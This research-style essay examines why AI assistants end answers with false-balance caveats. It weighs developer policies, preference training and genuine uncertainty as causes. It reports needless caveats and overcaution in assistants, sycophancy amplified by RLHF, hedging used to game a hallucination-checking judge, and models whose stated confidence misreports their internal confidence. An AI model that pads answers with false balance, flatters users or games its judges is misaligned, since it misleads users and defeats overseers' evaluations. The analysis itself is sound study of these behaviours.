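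The October revision was larger. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency, which means people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of. A model can also misreport its uncertainty by overstating it, as when it sounds unsure about a settled question.

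Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. A Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, adds that the user must ask for a viewpoint explicitly, and that the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what the user would like. So a user who writes impatiently, or whose earlier chats show strong political opinions, should still get a neutral answer about taxes.

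OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules on style. If the habit came from those rules, it should fade in models trained on the new text. But Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. The difficult case for balance is a factual question that people have made political, and examples about choosing between a shelter and a breeder or about the wrongness of slavery don't teach a model much about it.

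It is too early to see the new text's effects. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect it, and Constantin reports that the company is still testing new training methods to teach the five values.

### Anthropic's traits and constitution

In the article that presents its Paired Prompts evaluation, Anthropic lists some of the traits it has used in character training since early 2024. Under one trait, the model should try to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Under others, it should avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people disagree, and adopt "norms of professional reticence" about its own opinions on hot-button topics.

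These traits give a judge a reason to prefer a caveat. Suppose Claude writes two answers to the tax question. Both say that taxes on the wealthy should rise, but only the second ends with "some people disagree". The second sounds slightly less partisan, so it matches the traits slightly better and earns a higher score. An answer without a verdict would match best, but the judge can only compare the answers it has. Over many comparisons, training could teach the model to add the caveat as well as to withhold its opinion.

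The same traits shouldn't have this effect on settled questions, because the traits concern politics and reasonable disagreement. But they could if the judge classifies a settled question as political. American conservatives and liberals differ in their trust in vaccines, so a judge who asks whether an answer sounds partisan might mark down a plain statement of the medical evidence.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 closes much of this gap. Anthropic still wants Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions and not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, much as a mediator or civil servant would. But the constitution adds that this does not license false balance or cowardice about uncomfortable truths. Claude should be reticent on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics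 of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people don't welcome it.

Anthropic also treats vagueness as a failure of honesty. It uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately noncommittal answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people, and asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It also lists needless caveats among the familiar faults of an overcautious assistant. These passages clearly prohibit the vaccine answer's ending. If Claude still produces such endings, the constitution can't be the source, although the older traits might be.

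### Pressure from government and from bias tests

Developers also write and apply their policies under political pressure. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful when users seek factual information, and so must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. In guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these conditions into their contracts and to obtain documentation from vendors.

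Read literally, the order gives no support to false balance. Reliable information about vaccines and autism is neither incomplete nor contradictory in the relevant sense, so the truthfulness condition calls for a plain answer. But vendors still have a reason to add caveats. A vendor whose model breaks the conditions can lose the contract and pay the cost of removing the system, and it can't be certain which answers an official will see as ideological. Adding a sentence about other views is an easy way to reduce that risk. The order cannot explain where the habit came from, however, because OpenAI's rules on objectivity and Anthropic's traits are both more than a year older.

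OpenAI published its own test of political bias in October 2025, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, ranging from neutral questions to emotionally charged ones from either side. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* gives the example of an activist who asks why the country funds "racist border militarization". OpenAI wants ChatGPT to give balanced coverage without praising the question, joining in, or otherwise signaling that it agrees with the user's framing.

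A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each response for five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, escalating the user's emotional language, dismissing the user's viewpoint, covering one side more than the other without good reason, and refusing to engage. A balancing sentence at the end of an answer counts as none of these. It can improve the score by making coverage look less lopsided and an opinion look less personal. A developer who used this test to choose between two versions of a model would have no reason to reject the one with more caveats.

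OpenAI asks for proportion in the Model Spec, and a model can fail at this by giving a serious view too little room or a refuted view too much. The company's political bias test catches the first failure but would probably miss the second. This isn't a flaw in the test, which has a different purpose, but it shows how a sensible written aim can lead to a lopsided measurement. According to the article on the test, the grader is also an OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, so any preference for balance it acquired in training would carry over into its scores.

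### Whether models do what the documents ask

OpenAI measures compliance with the Model Spec as a whole. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 clauses. Each prompt is a short conversation with a brief rubric defining compliance for that case. GPT-5 Thinking scores the response from 1 to 7 using the Spec, the conversation and the rubric. The evaluation takes the median of five scores and counts a 6 or 7 as compliant.

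| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

These figures support one part of the policy view, that the text and the behaviour are connected. Newer models follow the Spec more closely, and Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the gain to real improvements in alignment, though they note that the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. But GPT-5.4 Thinking still failed on roughly 77 of the 596 prompts and GPT-4o on roughly 167, enough failures that they could include a habit the Spec forbids.

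The evaluation can't show whether undercutting caveats are among the failures. Guo and Wolfe report results for whole sections of the Spec but not for the clauses on objectivity. A separate score for those clauses would mean little anyway, because the test averages fewer than three prompts per clause. Guo and Wolfe call the test a "low-resolution view" and warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously. The rubrics also direct the grader to the clause under test. If a prompt tests whether the model corrects a false belief, and the model does so but then adds "both views deserve consideration", the grader may well mark the response as compliant. The highest score went to the model that did the grading, which may be a coincidence or a sign of bias toward its own answers.

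Even when a clause is clear, people can disagree about what breaches it. *SpecEval* (2025) illustrates this with OpenAI's rule that the assistant should be optimistic but realistic. A user who keeps failing exams asks for a message that guarantees success through hope alone, and the reply promises that success is bound to come. The reply seems to break the rule, but the user asked for exactly that message, and OpenAI lets users override many of its defaults.

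Studies of particular models give more direct but mixed evidence. The policy view fits some behavior on value questions, such as Gemma's refusal to take a side on abortion, Claude Sonnet 5's frequent omission of a verdict, and ChatGPT's neutral essays on Swedish policy proposals. But OpenAI's rules call for its models to take no stance on most moral questions, and in Timoneda's tests its GPT still matched each user's politics on abortion.

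OpenAI's release notes also provide evidence against this view. In March 2026 the company announced that a GPT-5.3 Instant update "reduces unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the change reflected user feedback. The same notes list no revision of the Model Spec between December 2025, when the main change concerned teenagers, and August 2026. So OpenAI reduced the caveats while the written policy stayed the same. In the note, OpenAI doesn't specify which kinds of caveats it reduced, and some may have been safety warnings. Still, something other than the written policy determined how many caveats the model gave, and OpenAI considered some of them a mistake.

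The available evidence is against the remaining possibility, that models overapply a rule meant for value questions. The idea is plausible because a model has to decide what type of question it faces before it can apply the right rule, and a question about vaccines looks political. But if that were the main cause, false balance should be most common on scientific questions that have become political and rare on those that haven't. Cheon found almost no false balance on climate, vaccines and evolution, and the chatbots in the BMJ Open study did better on vaccines than on athletic performance. Neither study is a clean test of the idea, but athletic performance is rarely a partisan topic, so a rule about political neutrality is unlikely to explain a model's errors there.

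## The view that preference data rewards it

When OpenAI cut back ChatGPT's caveats in March 2026, it cited user feedback and did not change its written policy. If feedback can remove caveats from a model, it may also have introduced them. On this view, training turns a slight preference among judges for balanced-sounding answers into a habit in the model. The mathematics of preference training shows that this could easily happen, but it is much less clear that judges have that preference.

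### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A preference record shows only that a judge chose one answer over another. To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Here exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other wins about 73% of the time. The reward model learns the scores that best fit the recorded choices.

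The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. Without any restraint, the assistant could drift toward whatever strange text the reward model happens to overrate, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard version, in which training maximises

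average reward − *λ* × KL(*π*, *π*₀)

where *π*₀ is the starting model, *π* is the trained one, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved. The penalty coefficient *λ* sets the price of moving. (Shapira and colleagues write the formula with its inverse, which they call *β*.) The problem has an exact solution, in which the trained model gives each answer *y* the probability

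*π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / *λ*) / *Z*

and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Because *λ* is usually small, dividing by it makes small differences in reward count for a lot.

Suppose judges see pairs of answers that differ only in a closing paragraph about how others see the matter, and they prefer the version with the paragraph 55% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the paragraph raises an answer's reward by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of including it by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. If the starting model added the paragraph to 20% of its answers, the odds rise from 1:4 to 7.4:4. The paragraph then appears in about 65% of answers, more than three times as often as before, even though a hundred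 comparisons would not reliably detect the judges' preference.

The same calculation with other preferences gives these results:

| How often judges prefer the paragraph | Reward gap | Share of answers with it after training |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 3% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 27% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 65% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 94% |

The first row matters as much as the fourth. If judges slightly dislike the paragraph, the same training nearly eliminates it, so the view depends on whether judges like or dislike it.

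The size of the effect depends on the penalty. With a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.1, a 55% preference would raise the share only from 20% to 23%. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) use a coefficient of 0.1 for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

The example also assumes that the paragraph adds the same 0.20 points to every answer, that the reward model learns this gap exactly, and that training reaches the solution. Real training only approximates the solution, and stopping early produces a smaller shift. The first assumption is the least realistic. Suppose the 55% is an average of 70% on questions like the tax one and 40% on questions like the vaccine one. If the reward model distinguished the two kinds of question, training would put the paragraph in nearly every tax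 answer and remove it from nearly every vaccine answer. Otherwise, training would add it to both, and the assistant would learn a habit of false balance even though judges usually preferred the vaccine answers without the paragraph.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that the shift is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the starting model's answers that show the behaviour, so the shift almost vanishes when *p* is near 0 or 1. In the worked example, a paragraph that started in 1% of answers would end up in about 7%. This may partly explain why Cheon found so little false balance on climate, vaccines and evolution. If a pretrained model seldom shows false balance on such questions, a mild preference for balance has little to amplify.

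Developers can also use a reward model without training the assistant on it, by generating several drafts and keeping the one that scores highest. The size of the score gap can then be irrelevant. Suppose five drafts are equally good apart from the caveat paragraph, and each has a 20% chance of including it. At least one draft will include it 67% of the time, and a draft that does will be chosen whether the paragraph adds 0.20 points or 0.02. Real drafts differ in ways that matter more than a closing paragraph, which weakens the effect.

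Shapira and colleagues developed the theory to explain agreement with users' false beliefs. They found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that optimising for those scores changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. The theorem applies equally well to balance caveats, but the measurements cover only agreement with false beliefs.

### An AI judge that rewarded hedges

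The clearest evidence for the view comes from answers about images. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, counted hedges in VLFeedback, a preference dataset rated by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. They kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 15%. The preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48. The share of answers with at least one hedge differed much less, at 60.6% and 55.5%, so the higher total came mostly from hedged answers containing more hedges each.

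Direct preference optimisation on these pairs made LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, use 2.3 times as many hedges across three benchmarks. On one of them, the share of its answers with a hedge rose from 11% to 55%.

The preferred answers may simply have been more accurate, and accurate answers about blurry pictures may contain more hedges. Liang and colleagues partly address this objection. When they relabelled the data by how well the image supported each answer, the preferred answers had only 1.02 times as many hedges. They also added hedges to 96 of LLaVA's answers, changing "no one is sitting on the bench" to "no one appears to be sitting on the bench", for example. Three current models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, scored the rewritten answers slightly higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points. But the rewriting also added an opening phrase about "the visual information in the image"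 and a closing sentence of filler, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the hedges.

Hedging can help an image description score well with a judge that looks for invented details. The judge can fault "there is a dog" when the picture has no dog, but "there appears to be a dog" is harder to mark as false. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, allows each caption a quota of uncertain phrases, with more for longer captions, and cuts the reward by about 10% for each phrase over the quota. Five extra phrases reduce the reward by about 39%. The stated purpose is to stop a model from gaming the judge through systematic hedging.

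These hedges differ from the one that ends the vaccine answer. The most common phrases counted were forms of "suggest", "appear to be" and "indicate", which often introduce an inference about a picture, as in "suggesting that it is a cold day". A judge may like such phrases because they make a description richer. None of the phrases that Liang and colleagues list is used to report that other people disagree, so the study shows that training with an AI judge can give a model a verbal habit, but not that it leads a model to add caveats about disagreement.

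### Why length has to match

Liang and colleagues were right to match the answers for length, because longer answers have more room for hedges and judges have often favoured longer answers. A dataset that Puri and Prakash built as an experimental control shows how large the resulting confusion can be. It has 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, in which the politer answer carries the label "chosen". The chosen answers average 6.05 hedge words and the others 4.43, a difference of 37%. But the chosen answers are also 29% longer, and the number of hedges per token is only about 6% higher. (Puri and Prakash also report the differences as 27% and 23%, which are shares of the larger average.)

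Puri and Prakash assigned the labels for these pairs by design, without judges, so even the remaining 6% isn't evidence of what judges like. But a reward model they trained on the politeness labels also became more sensitive to hedges, so a developer who wanted only a warmer tone might accidentally get more caveats too.

Length used to be a plausible explanation for the balance caveat. If judges favour longer answers, any closing paragraph raises the score, whatever it contains. This explanation has become less likely as developers have corrected for length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared correct solutions to school mathematics problems with wordier versions of the same solutions, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. An older reward model favoured the wordy versions, but several newer ones favoured the shorter versions and sometimes scored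 a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Adding a balancing paragraph would mostly lower an answer's score under a reward model like that.

### Judges who penalise doubt

Most of the work on expressed uncertainty contradicts the view. In an early study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions about capital cities, with replies in 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements that explicitly expressed certainty scored 0.82, and statements that expressed doubt scored −1.86. If these are treated as Bradley-Terry scores, a judge would choose the plain statement over the doubtful one more than 99% of the time.

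Doubt accounts for less than half of that gap. Adding "I'm certain" to a plain answer lowered the score by 3.2 points, and replacing certainty with doubt lowered it by another 2.7. The reward model seems to have penalized any comment on the answer, and doubtful comments most.

Zhou and colleagues also examined the data behind this reward model and found a much weaker preference against expressions of doubt, which appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, judges preferred texts with such expressions 9% less often than plain texts. That is a gap of well under one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, compared with 5.9 points in the reward model. The reward model's gap may be so large because the questions were about capitals, and doubt about a simple fact looks like ignorance. Still, a reward model can penalize doubt much more than the people whose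 choices it was trained on, and the worked example doesn't account for this.

The assistants' behaviour fits the scores. Among the GPT-3 and Llama 2 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the pretrained versions expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the versions trained on human feedback did the opposite. If preference training added doubt to answers, the shift should have been towards doubt.

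AI judges of the same period had the same bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a reply, and asked only whether the reply was correct. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct replies when they were plain, but 47.8% when they included an expression of doubt. Llama 3 70B dropped only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and larger models were generally less sensitive to such wording. Human judges given the same task ignored the wording and focused on correctness. People who compare answers for overall quality aren't told to judge only correctness, which may be why preference data shows a mild dislike of doubt.

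Although this bias shrinks as models grow, it has not disappeared from reward models. Fein and colleagues tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones, including the leader on a standard ranking of reward models. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" on questions of knowledge and reasoning. By their standard, which closely resembles the ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec, a hedge should lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. All five reward models preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong answers. Their accuracy at choosing a right answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer included the hedge.

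*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that a length penalty should make the problem worse, because hedges are among the easiest words for a model to cut. The researchers infer this from earlier results and did not test it directly.

Training against a typical reward model probably teaches an assistant to drop its statements of uncertainty on questions with a right answer, including statements it should keep. A vaccine answer that ends with "no study can exclude a tiny effect" would lose points. None of these experiments tested a sentence like "some people disagree", so it is harder to infer how that kind of caveat would score.

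### What human raters reward

Studies like these test whether judges like a particular wording. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead searched seven preference datasets for whatever distinguished the winning answers. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, took the difference between the two lists in each pair, and trained a small network to break these differences down into 32 recurring features. They then used a language model to describe each feature in words, based on pairs where that feature was strong. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

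Each effect is an answer's win rate when it has a feature minus its win rate when its opponent has that feature. On this scale, the 55% preference in the worked example would be about +10 points, because the answer with the paragraph wins 55% of the time and the answer without it wins 45%.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects, with no direct answer | −14 |
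| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty in place of an answer | −10 |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | Neutral discussion of religion | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Leaves out the arguments of both sides | 0 |
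| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences | +1 |

HH-RLHF is an early Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and LMArena collects votes from people who compare chatbots online. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment talked with language models about values, and the PRISM conversations were often on contentious topics. The Reddit data comes from votes on forum posts.

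The first four rows match the experiments on reward models, since people also dislike uncertainty. But two of them, from HH-RLHF and PRISM, are about answers in which uncertainty replaces a direct reply. An assistant that says taxes on the wealthy should rise, gives its reasons, and then notes that people disagree has still replied directly, so those two penalties may not apply to a caveat added after an answer.

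The PRISM rows are the best human evidence for the view. PRISM raters favoured a neutral tone, by about the margin assumed in the worked example, and marked down answers that asserted definitive opinions. They also marked down answers that declined to give any opinion on a controversial topic. Movva and colleagues conclude that these raters want the model to engage with "the right amount of balance" and prefer responses that present multiple viewpoints.

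The second part of that conclusion is doubtful. An answer can be worded neutrally without mentioning anyone who disagrees. The only PRISM feature that directly concerns both sides' arguments had no effect on the win rate. If raters wanted to hear from the other side, answers that left it out should have won less often.

The feature descriptions are also rough. In PRISM, one feature described as a neutral tone without first-person opinions raised the win rate by 5 points, and another with almost the same description lowered it by 8. Movva and colleagues warn that a short description rarely captures a feature completely, and recommend reading the underlying answers. The features also recover only about two thirds of what a trained reward model can predict about raters' choices, so they could miss a preference for balancing sentences.

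The effects are correlations, and raters may be responding to something that merely accompanies a neutral tone. But a reward model learns from the same correlations, so it will reward a neutral tone even if the raters liked something else.

### Doubt about a fact and mention of another view

The conflicting results might be consistent if judges penalise doubt about a fact but reward the mention of another viewpoint. The two are easy to confuse because both soften an answer. But an assistant looks ignorant when it says "I'm not sure that vaccines are safe", and informed and courteous when it says "some people disagree".

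*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that human raters punish rudeness, refusals and admissions of ignorance, so training produces models that are polite and confident regardless of what they know. The paper is philosophical and offers no new data. But if raters do want both politeness and confidence, "some people disagree" is close to ideal, because it is gracious toward the other side without admitting that the assistant is ignorant of anything.

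The evidence supports the first half of this idea well. Older and newer reward models, AI judges and human raters all tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. The main exception is the image data, where the judge was checking for invented details and so had less reason to penalize hedging.

The second half has much weaker support. The preference for neutral wording in PRISM is consistent with it, and *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that balanced answers can win broad approval even on very contentious issues. But other results count against it. Presenting both sides had no effect, and in Community Alignment, telling users that the answer depends on their own preferences brought almost no gain. LMArena voters also penalized a framing that includes attributing claims to third parties, as "some people disagree" does.

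AI judges also disagree with one another. In Anthropic's test of political bias, Claude penalised empty remarks about complexity that GPT-5 sometimes accepted. Developers can also write a penalty for such remarks into a grader's instructions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a grader whose rubric lists "verdict avoidance" as a fault and gives the empty summary "X remains a significant debate" as an example. Training with that grader would do little to reward a model for ending its tax answer with "some people disagree" unless the model also explained who disagrees and why.

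A fairly simple experiment could settle the matter. A researcher would end the vaccine answer and the tax answer in three ways, all equal in length: with a statement of uncertainty, a report that others disagree, or a harmless remark about scope. Several reward models would score all six versions, and human raters would compare them in pairs. If the models and raters penalise doubt and reward other viewpoints, they should rate the report of disagreement above the harmless remark and the statement of uncertainty below it. The vaccine result would be more informative because it isn't known whether they reward a mention of dissenters who are wrong. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from their data, and Fein and colleagues tested only doubt. If mentioning dissenters is rewarded only on the tax question, preference data could explain why assistants sound neutral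 about politics, but it could explain false balance about vaccines only if the reward model failed to distinguish the two kinds of question.

The answer may also differ between developers. Movva and colleagues found that datasets often reward opposite things. Reddit and LMArena users liked flippant jokes, while HH-RLHF's raters disliked them. A developer who relied on LMArena votes would train noncommittal framing out of its assistant, while one who relied on conversations like PRISM's would reward a neutral tone. These differences could help explain why Grok 4.6 gave verdicts on public policy so much more often than Claude Sonnet 5 in the tests by Pradhan and colleagues. However, many developers mix several datasets, and opposite preferences can cancel out, which would leave the assistant with roughly the habits it brought from pretraining.

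## The view that the caveat reports real uncertainty

According to both the policy and preference views, the caveat comes from training that rewarded a way of writing, regardless of what the model knew about the question. But the caveat could also be honest. If a model has good reason to doubt its main answer, a caveat expressing that doubt corrects an overconfident opening, and deleting the caveat would make the answer worse.

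### Why an honest caveat might come last

A language model draws one token at a time from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Suppose a user asks whether a supplement prevents migraines, and the model assigns a 70% probability to "yes" and 30% to "no". Its reply starts with one of those words, and neither shows how close the choice was. If the reply starts with "yes", the model can't go back and delete it, so any sign of the 30% probability of "no" has to come later, as a qualification.

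Preference training could make a model even less likely to state its doubt openly. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) cite growing evidence that pretrained models represent their own uncertainty well, but that later training degrades this and leaves them overconfident. Reward models also tend to give low scores to open doubt, so a model might learn to write "some people disagree" instead of "I'm not sure". This is speculation, and the argument for early commitment is also based on how models generate text, not on experiments.

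Early commitment is also a weaker explanation for reasoning models, which reason at length before they reply. They can compare both answers first and state any doubt in the opening sentence. If early commitment were the main cause of closing caveats, reasoning models should produce fewer of them than other models.

The case for expressing doubt applies wherever the doubt appears in an answer. Yona, Geva and Matias argue that models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to stay silent only when they are wrong. In their simulation, a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. A model that expresses doubt can give those answers and still warn the reader about the uncertain ones. They compare such a model to a doctor, whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis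 rather than for knowing everything.

### Being right, being sure and sounding sure

To test whether a caveat is honest, a researcher has to separate how often the model is right, how sure it is internally, and how sure it sounds, because these can differ widely. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, very hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It answered 11% of them correctly. The wording of its reasoning conveyed about 55% confidence, which was far above its accuracy but below all three estimates of its internal confidence, which ranged from 61% to 82%.

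Researchers usually estimate a model's internal confidence by repeated sampling. They ask the same question perhaps 20 more times and count how many of the new answers agree with the original. If a model gives 1961 as Barack Obama's year of birth and 18 of 20 further answers agree, its estimated confidence is 90%. Researchers with more access to the model can instead use the probabilities it assigned to each token, or its internal activations.

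Asking the model for a confidence score works less well than checking whether its repeated answers agree. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared the two approaches across 16 models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the models' stated scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing (0.490), while agreement scored 0.792. But agreement scored only 0.577 on high-school statistics questions, so it isn't always a good guide to correctness either.

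Repeated sampling can also overstate a model's certainty, because the same prompt may keep producing the same mistake. Wu and colleagues put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question and measured how much the answers changed. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than plain agreement between samples did, scoring 0.823 on SimpleQA. A model's answers may be consistent under one wording of a question but vary under another.

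In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) define the expressed confidence of a claim as the probability a reader would give it, judging only from the response. Researchers check a grader model's scores against human ratings of phrases such as "highly likely", then use the model to estimate this probability.

Researchers then compare these quantities in pairs. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy. To find the expected calibration error, a researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and computes

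ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, and the last factor is the gap between the share of right answers in the bin and its average confidence. If a model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, that bin has a gap of 0.2. A score of zero is perfect.

The Brier score also compares confidence with accuracy, but it penalizes each answer separately and then averages the penalties. Each penalty is (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and squaring makes the penalty especially large for confident errors.

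Faithfulness measures how closely a model's expressed confidence matches its internal confidence, whether or not its claims are true. A researcher takes the gap between the two for each claim, averages the gaps over the response, and subtracts the average from 1. The score falls when the model hedges a claim with high internal confidence or flatly states one with low internal confidence. A caveat should therefore raise the score if it reports real uncertainty and lower it if it doesn't.

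### The vaccine answer in numbers

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times whether vaccines cause autism, and it answers no 97 times. One of those answers opens with a sentence that conveys 97% confidence and ends by saying that some people disagree and both views deserve consideration. After reading the full response, readers are only 75% confident that vaccines don't cause autism.

| | Expressed confidence | Brier penalty if the answer is right | Brier penalty if it is wrong | Faithfulness of the main answer |
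|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97% | 0.0009 | 0.9409 | 1.00 |
| Full response | 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.78 |

The answer is right, so the closing caveat makes the penalty nearly 70 times larger. It also makes the response less faithful, since the model's confidence was 97% and the response expressed only 75%. If the caveat was meant to report the model's doubt, it exaggerated that doubt by 22 percentage points.

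A caveat like this can still improve the score on other questions. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the response conveys confidence *c*, the expected Brier penalty is

(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term doesn't depend on the wording, so the wording whose confidence is closer to *p* has the lower expected penalty. The midpoint between 75% and 97% is 86%, so the caveat lowers the expected penalty when the answer has less than an 86% chance of being right and raises it when the chance is higher.

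Suppose that 70 of 100 samples on the migraine question say the supplement works, and that the model is right about 70% of the time on questions like this. If the first sentence conveys 97% confidence, its expected penalty is 0.283. If the full response, with the caveat, conveys 75%, the expected penalty falls to 0.213 and faithfulness rises from 0.73 to 0.95. Here the caveat reports real uncertainty, as its defenders claim, and a developer who trained it away would make the model less honest.

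High faithfulness doesn't guarantee a true answer. If a model repeated a myth about vaccines in 97 of 100 samples and stated it with 97% confidence, the response would be perfectly faithful but would have a Brier penalty of 0.9409. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix.

### Whether hedges track internal confidence

The honest-caveat view holds only if models express more doubt when they have more of it. In 2024, they mostly did not. Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested five GPT and Gemini models on factual questions and found that, without special instructions, the models never hedged, even when their repeated answers contradicted one another. Their average faithfulness, with every level of internal confidence weighted equally, was between 0.52 and 0.57, close to the score of about 0.5 that a model gets if it always sounds certain. Asking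 the models to express their uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, but they often hedged on answers they were sure of.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in 16 models and 10 datasets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Without instructions to express doubt, the models' average faithfulness scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best of several simple instructions for each dataset raised them to between 0.50 and 0.62. Two methods designed to make confidence match accuracy made wording less faithful, lowering scores from above 0.5 to below 0.3.

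Newer models do somewhat better when prompted to reflect on their own confidence. With such prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61 on a revised version of the measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026). Two much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters each, reached 0.82 and 0.83 after training to express uncertainty faithfully and a rewriting step that turned their confidence scores into words. The poor scores of ordinary assistants can therefore be improved.

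Perhaps models use hedges consistently but give them their own meanings. A model might write "perhaps" whenever it is 90% sure, which would mislead a new reader but still carry information. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedging phrase, Liu and Cohan averaged the model's internal confidence across the sentences containing it, then checked whether the average was similar on other questions.

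Within one dataset, each hedge went with a fairly consistent level of confidence. GPT-5's confidence in a sentence differed from the average for its hedge by about 11 percentage points. When Liu and Cohan applied the average from one dataset to another, the difference grew to 26 points. The same phrase can go with quite different levels of confidence in medicine and in arithmetic, for instance, and a reader has no way to correct for this.

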